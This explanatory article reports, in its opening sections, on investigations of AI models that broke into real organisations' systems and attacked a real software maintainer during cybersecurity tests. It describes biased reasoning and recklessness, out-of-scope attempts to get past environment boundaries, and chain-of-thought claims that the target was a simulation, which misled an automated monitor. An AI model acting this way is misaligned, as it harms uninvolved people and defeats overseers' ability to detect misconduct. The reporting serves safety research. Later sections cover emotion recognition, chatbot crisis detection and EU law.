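In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice target and retrieving a hidden piece of data. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment and they could in fact reach the internet.

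The first diagnosis, in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), was that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. The company considered this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. Two of the three models kept referring to a simulation in their chains of thought, which supported this reading.

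A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) revised the diagnosis. It named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, but it also still blamed the test set-up. It advised testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). This is good advice beyond security testing, because an instruction applies whatever the agent finds. A claim can turn out to be false, and an agent that finds a working connection after reading that there is none has some reason to suspect the connection is fake.

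In September, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation and instead attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even though this could do harm. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

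### What changed each model's behaviour

Anthropic assessed three of the models in depth, partly by re-running the incidents with edited evidence. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, change something the model has just read, let the model continue many times, and count how often it takes the same action. If a model attacked because it believed its target was simulated, good evidence that the target was real should stop it.

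| Model | What it took the target to be | What had little effect | What reliably stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | A record showing a years-old business | A note that access was prohibited |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Signs, such as certificates, that the internet was real | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet |
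| An internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | A real company's name | A statement, placed in its own reasoning, that the environment was real |

Opus 4.7's behavior comes closest to an ordinary misreading. It came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and assumed that it had permission to attack. Adding the business record barely changed how often it engaged the company's system (from 69% of continuations to 67%), as one would expect if it already considered the company real. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, with nearly all of the remaining engagement limited to reading, and a direct note cut it to zero.

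But Opus 4.7 questioned whether it was authorised in only 1.5% of the re-runs. When researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The researchers' questions were enough to correct its false belief, and the model could have asked itself the same questions.

Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. When it was about to commit to its plan, signs that the internet was real raised the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. Its supposed belief that it was in a simulation therefore predicted what it would write much better than what it would do. The outright statement stopped the original plan in every continuation, but in 22% of them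 the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Whether the target was real seems to have affected what Mythos 5 did, but only once there was no doubt left. This distinguishes recklessness from a false belief. In one exchange the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. If attacking a real system is a hundred times as bad as stopping for no reason, the arithmetic from the Downloads folder example gives an expected harm of 5 for going ahead and 0.95 for stopping, so the model should have stopped. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2% at most. At 1% the two expected harms are almost equal, which makes it easier to justify continuing.

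The internal research model, which Anthropic expects to be about as capable as Mythos 5, used roughly 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) testing whether its internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Much later, the model recognised a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped. In July Anthropic cited this as a hopeful sign about its newest model, but when researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

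One good decision in one run had looked like good judgement. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would stop within a hundred actions in about 43% of cases. If the chances aren't independent, it might never stop, and Anthropic doesn't know whether they are. However, when the model had a command for abandoning an impossible task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone offline. The lack of a way to quit probably contributed to this incident.

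It also contributed to a fourth, which Anthropic found in August and has examined less closely. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work. The model then broke into an outside system that it took to be part of the exercise.

### What a re-run can and cannot show

Re-running an edited transcript shows how the edit changes the model's behaviour without relying on the model's account of itself. But the rest of the transcript stays in place, including any harmful steps the model has already taken, and the model may continue them just because they are there. Another language model usually simulates the outside world, sometimes unconvincingly, and a third grades the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between versions of a transcript more than the absolute rates, because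 a grader that is too strict or too lenient will be that way for both versions.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 would stop when reminded that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% when one turn followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. A model that had merely misunderstood the scope should have stayed corrected for longer than three turns, so Anthropic suspects that a kind of momentum kept it going.

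There may be another explanation. The turns after the inserted reminder presumably come from the original run, which had no reminder. The model therefore reads a record in which it appears to ignore the reminder, and might infer that the reminder doesn't apply to what it is doing. A new run with a reminder given partway through would be a fairer test.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident that July. It had deliberately given models internet access, and Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Willison quotes the institute's first report, which left open how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

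To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary left after compaction, the process that may have lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait. They added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the model's target, a software maintainer, was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued its attack in every sample they observed. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

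The last figure is alarming for an explicit prohibition, but the prohibition also stopped 22 of 25 attacks that sixteen facts had failed to stop. Opus 4.7 similarly ignored facts about its target but obeyed statements about permission. Models may learn in training to obey explicit prohibitions without learning to infer from the facts when not to act.

Re-runs also work less well on models that recognise them. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it noticed that it was in a simulation too often for its behaviour to be very informative. They think that Claude Opus 5.5 may have behaved better than earlier models partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested.

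### Asking the model

Researchers can also stop a transcript, insert a question as if a person had interrupted, and see how the model answers. Järviniemi and colleagues found that after about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it was left to continue the task with the same information, it attacked. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do real harm.

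Asking a model about harm makes it consider harm, which it may not otherwise do, so its answer doesn't establish that it recognized the harm when it acted and disregarded it. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions also depends on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 gave answers that clearly conflicted with their actions.

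Anthropic also found that a model's answers changed with the wording of the question. In one exchange, Opus 4.7 put the probability that it was authorised at 95%. When asked to divide its probability among three descriptions of the target, it gave an average of 25% to a real company unrelated to the exercise, which could hardly have authorised anything. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When researchers asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some risk, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

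Answers like these suggest that something other than the facts affects what the model says. They are poor evidence of a settled belief, because the model may not have one.

### Telling bias from an honest mistake

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of these results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. Anthropic uses this difference as part of its evidence that the model's reasoning was biased.

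The comparison is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the copies saw each result without the preceding context, including the instruction that there was no internet access. In Abbaschian's formula, their background knowledge $K$ was different, and even a perfectly rational reader with the same difference in knowledge would have judged the same certificate differently. The researchers also asked the copies directly whether each result was real, but nobody had asked the model during the run. A fairer test would also give the copies the original instructions.

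Changes within the run are more convincing, since the instructions stayed the same throughout. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the harm occurred at around action 1,400, even though evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating. Then the software condensed the transcript for the second time, and the share rose to about 40%. It had fallen after the first condensing, so shortening the transcript doesn't reliably raise it. But an estimate that changes this much with how the transcript is summarised isn't tracking the evidence very well.

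Another clue is whether the errors all favor the same conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models made about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, models found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. Honest mistakes should at least occasionally support the opposite conclusion. However, the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and people are slower to notice a bad argument for a conclusion they know to be right.

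All of this relies on reading what the models wrote, and a chain of thought can leave out what drove an action, as the tests with hints showed. Anthropic still trusts reading the chain of thought and asking follow-up questions more than other methods, mainly because researchers have the most experience with them. This is slightly odd, because Anthropic had just retracted a diagnosis based on the chain of thought.

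### Looking inside the model

The remaining method is to examine the network's internal activity for signs that differ from the text. Anthropic used two tools for this. A natural language autoencoder turns the activity at one point in the text into a paragraph of English. The template lens measures how closely the activity resembles the average activity before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

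The first tool produced descriptions that included the idea of a real environment at 44 of the 234 points where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated. The second detected words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in comparable text. Both results hint at doubts that the model didn't write down, but the second difference is small, and the first tool's descriptions sometimes include invented details.

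The first tool also described some of the model's answers to follow-up questions as rationalisations, with phrases like "building a justification for continuing". This happened in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. Anthropic points out that the tool may just be describing the text, since a model that writes an argument for continuing is literally building a justification.

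For the internal research model, Anthropic found the same signal in 10 of the 210 answers where the model said it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on, but in none of the answers where it chose to stop. If the latter were the other 15 answers to that question, the difference means little, because a signal that appears in 5% of answers has about an even chance of being absent from 15. Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive by itself, which seems right.

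### Reasoning that misled a monitor

An agent's wrong account of why it acted can mislead an automated monitor before any investigator reads it. Anthropic uses a language model to review transcripts after the fact and flag sabotage or extreme recklessness. This monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident. The agent had repeatedly stated in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this and treated the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

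Removing the reasoning doesn't always work, however. The monitor also flagged the internal research model's incident, but probably only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it, since the harm wasn't obvious from the actions and results. Developers could run a monitor both with and without the reasoning and look most closely at cases where the two results differ, though this would produce more false alarms.

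Monitors that block actions as they happen did better. The new ones Anthropic built after the incidents reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A classifier from Anthropic's coding product, which checks each action before the agent can take it, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like a normal exercise.

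### From one incident to a disposition

Three incidents can't establish how a model generally behaves, so Anthropic built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Mythos 5 also tried to get past the boundaries of its test environment in about 60% of runs on ordinary programming and data tasks, so the problem isn't confined to security exercises. In another scenario, based on an attack by OpenAI's models on the company Hugging Face, none of the released Claude models Anthropic tested, including Mythos 5, carried out the attack.

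The high rates suggest a disposition, but they have an obvious weakness, because whenever a model did severe harm in the capture-the-flag exercises, it had said that something about the situation was fake, and in these exercises it was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence. Some models also say they are in a simulation during real use, and Mythos 5 said so while attacking real people.

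Biased reasoning can't fully explain Mythos 5's behavior. On a separate test that scored such reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, its median was 4. Several older models had medians of 5 or more, yet Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in only 21% and 22% of the capture-the-flag runs. Either the score doesn't measure the kind of bias that matters, or Mythos 5 was more reckless, or it was better at carrying out harmful plans.

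Training makes a difference. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training, when its median score was 6, and trained it on a broader set of exercises that reward appropriate behaviour, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. The median fell to 2. The company had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training, partly because employees found the model more usable without them, and now considers that a mistake. The released model's training had also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, though nobody has tested whether this made it less likely to check whether it had permission. Anthropic found no single root cause.

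Even so, people can easily read too much into behaviour like this. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, shares the faults of 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing.

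Their warning applies to both of Anthropic's diagnoses, since each attributes a human trait to a model, as an accusation of scheming would. The July version took a model's talk of a simulation as a sincere belief, and "motivated reasoning" attributes a motive. The edited re-runs support a plainer statement, that evidence of a real target changed what Mythos 5 wrote far more than what it did. They don't support a charge of scheming. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide evidence, and no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

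Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that built the models. In September Anthropic announced that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had agreed to investigate the incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR had published no findings on the incidents by early December 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked from that report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication.

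## How well can AI systems read emotions, and who catches their errors?

A user who types a curt "fine" after losing some reports may be satisfied, annoyed or too busy to argue. Emotion recognition means inferring such states from someone's face, voice, words or bodily signals. Its errors are hard to detect because nobody can compare the system's answer with the feeling itself, so most tests use another person's guess as the correct answer.

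### How a guess becomes the right answer

To build an emotion recogniser, developers collect recordings or texts and pay raters to label them. Raters either choose emotions from a list or score each example on two scales, valence (negative to positive) and activation (calm to excited). The developers then train a model to predict the labels and compare its predictions on new examples with raters' labels. A general-purpose language model can be used without this special training, but it is usually tested in a similar way.

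Errors can enter at every step. The people in the recordings may be acting, the list may lack the right word, and a clip may leave out whatever provoked the reaction. The most serious error is to treat the rater's impression as the person's feeling. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) distinguishes what a writer felt, what they expressed and what a reader perceived. A customer may hide her annoyance by being polite, and a rater may mistake the politeness for warmth. Most text datasets try to capture the expressed emotion, often by asking outside readers.

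El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured how much this matters. They used 273 monologues of about two minutes each. The speakers had rated their own valence and activation straight afterwards, and outside raters had scored short segments. Agreement between two sets of ratings $x$ and $y$ is

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(x,y)}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

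where $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma^2$ a variance. The result is 1 if the ratings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. It also drops if one set is consistently higher than the other. The model in this comparison worked from audio and had learned from raters' labels on podcasts:

| Comparison | Calm to excited | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|
| Outside raters and speakers | −0.04 | 0.30 |
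| Model and outside raters | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Model and speakers | 0.03 | 0.26 |

The model estimated fairly well how excited a speaker sounded to other people, but its estimates were almost unrelated to how excited the speaker reported feeling. A developer who tested it only against raters' labels would see the 0.48 and have no reason to suspect a problem.

In a second dataset, raters and speakers agreed much better, at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. But those speakers were acting, and they rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so they were judging themselves partly as outside observers.

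Predictions of valence also improved, to between 0.6 and 0.8, when people talked about something that mattered to them. The best of these results came from gpt-oss-20B, a language model that had also classified which passages were personally significant. It may have selected passages where the feeling was easy to read from the words.

Outside readers can also disagree with writers about what the writers felt in a written conversation. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared participants' own emotion labels for customer-service chats with outside annotators' labels. Agreement averaged about 0.21, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The annotators saw some messages as neutral even though the writers reported annoyance.

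### The dispute over facial expressions

Systems that read faces are also built on the assumption that facial expressions reliably show what people feel. According to basic-emotion theory, most closely associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a typical facial expression, with some variation. The opposing view is that people express the same emotion differently depending on the situation, who they are with and their culture.

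In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings and concluded that facial expressions don't reliably reveal emotions. People scowl when angry "approximately 25% of the time", Barrett said in the Association for Psychological Science's account of the review, and they also scowl when concentrating. Scientific American gives about 35%, but that figure includes people who make only some of the movements of a scowl.

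An analysis of 47 studies that Barrett's review drew on found the expected expression 19% of the time on average across the six emotions, and between 15 and 25% of the time for individual emotions. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) updated that work and found that the average co-occurrence of emotions and their predicted expressions was 0.13 for full expressions and 0.23 when partial ones counted too. The correlation between how strongly people reported an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it was 0.30.

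In one study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight smiled with both their eyes and mouth, the kind of smile researchers associate with real happiness. All eight were interacting with someone at the time.

A direct reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), uses Durán and Fernández-Dols's own data to reach the opposite conclusion. It points out that the association between emotions and the predicted signals is stronger than 76% of those found by earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology, and up to one and a half times as strong as the average finding in social psychology. It also argues that the original analysis left out studies that would have strengthened the association, including some on amusement.

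Much of this disagreement is about what to compare the numbers with. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions and faces are connected, but it accounts for only 9% of the variation, so it is a poor basis for judging one person. The 25% for scowling is the probability that an angry person scowls. A detector has to estimate the probability that a scowling person is angry, which also depends on how often people scowl when they aren't angry, and most studies haven't reported that.

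The strongest new data on the other side come from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, reacting to 2,185 short videos. The average facial reaction to a video predicted the average feeling it evoked, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. A single person's recording predicted that average feeling much less well, with correlations of only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan.

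These lower figures compare one viewer's face with what other viewers felt, so they don't measure how well a face reveals its owner's feelings. Viewers reacted so differently to the same video that even a perfect method could have reached only about 0.38 and 0.18. The high figures also need some caution, because participants were instructed to "Use your face expressively". Several of the researchers were affiliated with Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-reading software.

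The two sides have moved closer together. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, the basic-emotion theorists Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also consider gaze, voice, touch and movement. More signals may help, but physiological ones can vary within the same emotion. In anger, for example, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same.

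### Naming an emotion in a story and reading a person

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports how six language models did on five tests, with some questions about what people feel and others about how best to respond. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether he is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The models averaged 81%, while people in the original validation studies had averaged 56%. The questions were already public, so the models may have seen some in training. But ChatGPT-4 also wrote new tests that people found about as difficult as the originals, which is hard to explain by memory alone.

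The story in such a test, though, provides much of the information needed to identify the emotion. It states what happened and why it matters to Alfonso, and the answer is one of five words. A robot that sees Alfonso's face for a few seconds may have none of this.

Scores are much lower when models have to interpret recordings. In *MME-Emotion* (2025), every multimodal model tested (one that processes images, video or sound as well as text) scored below 40% on recognising emotions. Those models are more than a year old, but newer ones aren't necessarily better at this. *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026), which tests models on images, found that GPT-4o could outperform the much later GPT-5.1.

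Some apparent errors are faults in the labels. *MultiEmo-Bench* relabelled older images so that each could have several emotions, and found that the original labels had made models look worse than they were. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) was similarly lenient with dialogue, accepting any answer that matched at least one human annotator's, but eight language models still had trouble with the rarer emotions. A model can get a respectable average score by recognising neutral and cheerful remarks, but a company that wants to detect fear or despair needs it to recognise those too.

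Models read emotions best when actors perform them. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), the correlation between a model's scores for emotional intensity and human ratings of acted clips reached 0.83 after adjustment for noise in the ratings. That is high, but actors are trying to make an emotion visible, and even they differ in how they do it. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for detailed scenarios, and only three of the 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) had moderately reliable expressions.

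People at work are harder to read because they often aren't trying to express anything. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 on 36 videos of a robot handing objects to people who were building and painting a bird feeder. An older system, which classified faces and listed nearby objects, tended to describe people more negatively than human observers did. Gemini took the whole scene into account and could describe a serious face as concentration.

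Gemini's descriptions were closer in meaning to the observers' than the older system's were (0.86 against 0.77, where 1 is identical), mostly because Gemini wrote fuller sentences and named objects better. When both systems had to give a single emotion word, the scores were 0.81 and 0.80, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a scale from −1 to 1, the more positive of the two Gemini versions described people as 0.58 more positive than the observers did, whereas the older system described them as 0.43 more negative. The paper treats Gemini's positive gap as good alignment, but a robot that classifies everyone as content will miss people who are unhappy.

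In a second experiment, 40 people worked with a robot that deliberately stopped too far away and then apologised. They preferred an apology adapted to the emotion Gemini had detected over a fixed one. They may have preferred it because it seemed more personal as much as because Gemini had read their emotion accurately. Testing an apology adapted to the wrong emotion would have helped separate these explanations.

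### Culture, race and autism

Cowen and colleagues trained one model on American faces and another on Japanese faces. Each performed worse on faces from the other country. Most of this loss disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how intensely people in each country moved their faces, because Japanese participants showed joy, disgust and some other emotions much less strongly than Americans did. A detector set up for American customers could therefore rate a delighted Japanese customer as only mildly pleased. The study had only 61 Japanese participants, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

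Cultures also differ in which emotion they read in a face. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that basic-emotion theory treats as fear. The same event can evoke different feelings in different cultures, too. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) collected emotional responses in several languages and found 326 labels of embarrassment in the Japanese texts, compared with an average of about 207 per language. A system trained on another language's labels might predict anger or amusement instead of embarrassment.

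Racial bias can come from both the images and the raters. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) found that only 4% of the images it sampled showed people with the darkest skin tone. Adding more images wouldn't fix biased labels. The audit cites research showing that people in schools are more likely to see Black children than white children as angry, and a model trained on such judgements will reproduce them as correct answers. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) raises a similar problem for emotion AI applied to text in African American Vernacular English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak.

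AI systems may misread autistic people's emotions, though the risk is hard to quantify. Someone who looks away or speaks in a flat voice may be interested and happy, but a rater who expects eye contact could label them bored, and a model trained on that label would learn the mistake. The problem also affects research on empathic accuracy, which compares an observer's ratings of a storyteller's emotions with the storyteller's own. *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person* explains that these studies have mostly used storytellers who aren't autistic, so its own study used an autistic man's stories. The same method would suit AI systems, because it defines errors by the autistic person's own account rather than a stranger's impression.

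### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector's alarms can be mostly false. Suppose 50 of a helpline's 1,000 callers are distressed. A detector that flags 80% of distressed callers (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity) would flag 40 distressed callers and 95 others, so about 70% of its alarms would be false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
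|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not distressed | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, or about 30%, and the detector misses 10 distressed callers. The false alarms outnumber the correct ones because there are 19 times as many callers who aren't distressed, and a small share of a large group can exceed a large share of a small one. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of callers who are distressed,

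$$P(\text{distressed} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}$$

The helpline could require stronger signs of distress before the detector flags a call, which would reduce the false alarms but miss more distressed callers. Which error is worse depends on what the helpline does after a flag. The 95 false alarms may not matter much if a flag only moves a caller up the queue, but they matter a great deal if it sends police to the caller's home.

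The example also assumes that somebody knows which 50 callers are distressed. If the developer measured sensitivity against raters' labels, the system detects 80% of the callers who *sound* distressed, and the 10 misses don't include callers who hide their distress well.

### Chatbots and users in crisis

Chatbots have to recognise distress in a far larger population, where it is far rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show possible signs of three problems in a given week. It also reported how often two versions of GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in more than 1,000 difficult test conversations of each kind:

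| Kind of conversation | Share of weekly users | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

The 0.15% figure for suicide covers explicit signs of planning or intent. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million users a week discuss suicide and self-harm. Applied to a million ordinary users, the helpline's detector would produce 1,200 correct flags and 99,850 false ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be right. For half the flags to be right without missing more people, the detector's specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.88%. OpenAI also compares the problem to testing for rare diseases, and accepts some false positives to find more of the real cases.

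The compliance scores don't measure detection alone, since a model can recognise distress and still respond badly. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so a 91% score doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails 9% of suicidal users. The large gains are also uncertain, because OpenAI used the same detailed guides to teach the model and to define a good response, and an automated grader did the scoring. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 39 to 52% fewer undesired responses from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o, but they agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time.

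The prevalence figures count only people whose messages contained signs that OpenAI's methods could recognise, so they may omit someone who asks about bridges and never mentions despair.

OpenAI has changed its system several times since these problems became public. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason for longer before they answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

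OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the most relevant later change. ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes on serious safety concerns and can use them in later conversations, because a question that looks harmless can mean something else if the user expressed suicidal thoughts the day before. In internal tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 30% to about 42% or from 70% to about 97%.

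The notes can also be wrong. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note could carry a misreading into the next conversation, and the user would have no obvious way to know why the chatbot had become so careful.

### Who corrects the errors?

People have the best evidence of what they feel, and can often correct a chatbot, for example by explaining that an alarming line was a song lyric. But they have to know that the system has made a judgement. A caller whom a detector has labelled "angry" may notice only that the company is treating them oddly. People also can't always name their own feelings, and someone in crisis may have reasons to hide them. ChatGPT now lets users nominate a trusted contact in advance, but NPR reports that someone already in crisis may find the feature hard to set up.

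A human reviewer who listens to the helpline's flagged calls can remove false alarms but can't find the 10 missed callers, because their calls are among the 865 that nobody reviews.

Reviewers also may not be better judges than the system. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to label 729 of their own posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Six other people and five language models then labelled each post. Precision is the share of an annotator's labels that matched the author's, recall is the share of the author's labels that the annotator found, and F1 combines the two:

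| Annotators | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People of the author's age group, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People who differed on at least two of these | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models were no more precise than people with a similar background to the author, but did better because they found more of the emotions the author had listed. These people matched or beat the models at recognising grief, sadness and curiosity, which is some reason to keep such people involved where sadness matters. All the scores are low, even though authors had labelled what they thought the post expressed, not what they had privately felt.

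These readers were strangers looking at a screenshot. A reviewer who knows the person or can call them back might well do better, but the advantage would come from having more information, not from being human. Without that information, replacing the system's guess with a reviewer's could make the answer worse, even though the record would show that a person had checked it.

Systems can correct some of their own errors if they get more context, as OpenAI's notes across conversations suggest. A second opinion from another model is less useful, since two models that learned from similar text and labels may agree only because they make the same mistake. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, models chose the same emotion in 59 to 69% of cases, depending on the dataset, even where annotators had accepted several.

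### What the EU bans

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble justifies the ban by citing the technology's limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues identified in the research on faces.

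Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns. It doesn't cover software that analyses the wording of an employee's emails. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions under the Act, so a camera may check whether a driver is falling asleep. But the Commission interprets the exceptions strictly, and an employer can't use the medical exception to monitor staff for burnout.

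Emotion recognition that remains legal generally counts as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems, which include human oversight, were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments to the Act postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendments came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply to emotion recognition from 2 December 2027, according to another law firm, Paul, Weiss. The amendments didn't postpone the duty to tell people that an emotion-recognition system is analysing them, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Portuguese law firm VdA.

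Under the EU's AI Act, a company may analyse callers' voices for distress if it tells them. It may use the same software on the staff who answer only for medical or safety reasons. ChatGPT's detection of distress in typed messages doesn't count as emotion recognition under the Act, because the words alone are not biometric data.

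## How can an AI system notice that it may have misunderstood?

The agent in the Downloads folder had some warning before it deleted the reports. "Clean up" has more than one meaning, several of the files looked like finished documents, and permanent deletion can't be undone. An agent that notices such signs must decide whether they justify interrupting the user. Researchers have worked out when a question is worth the interruption, but current agents often ask at the wrong times.

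### Signs of a possible misreading

The simplest sign that a system may have misunderstood a request is that the request has several plausible readings. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks an AI research assistant for the top papers by "Peter Clark", a name that many researchers may share. The assistant could ask which one the user means, or it could pick the Peter Clark who works in the user's field or whom the user has cited before. Picking one avoids a question, but this approach fails if the user is reading up on a new field.

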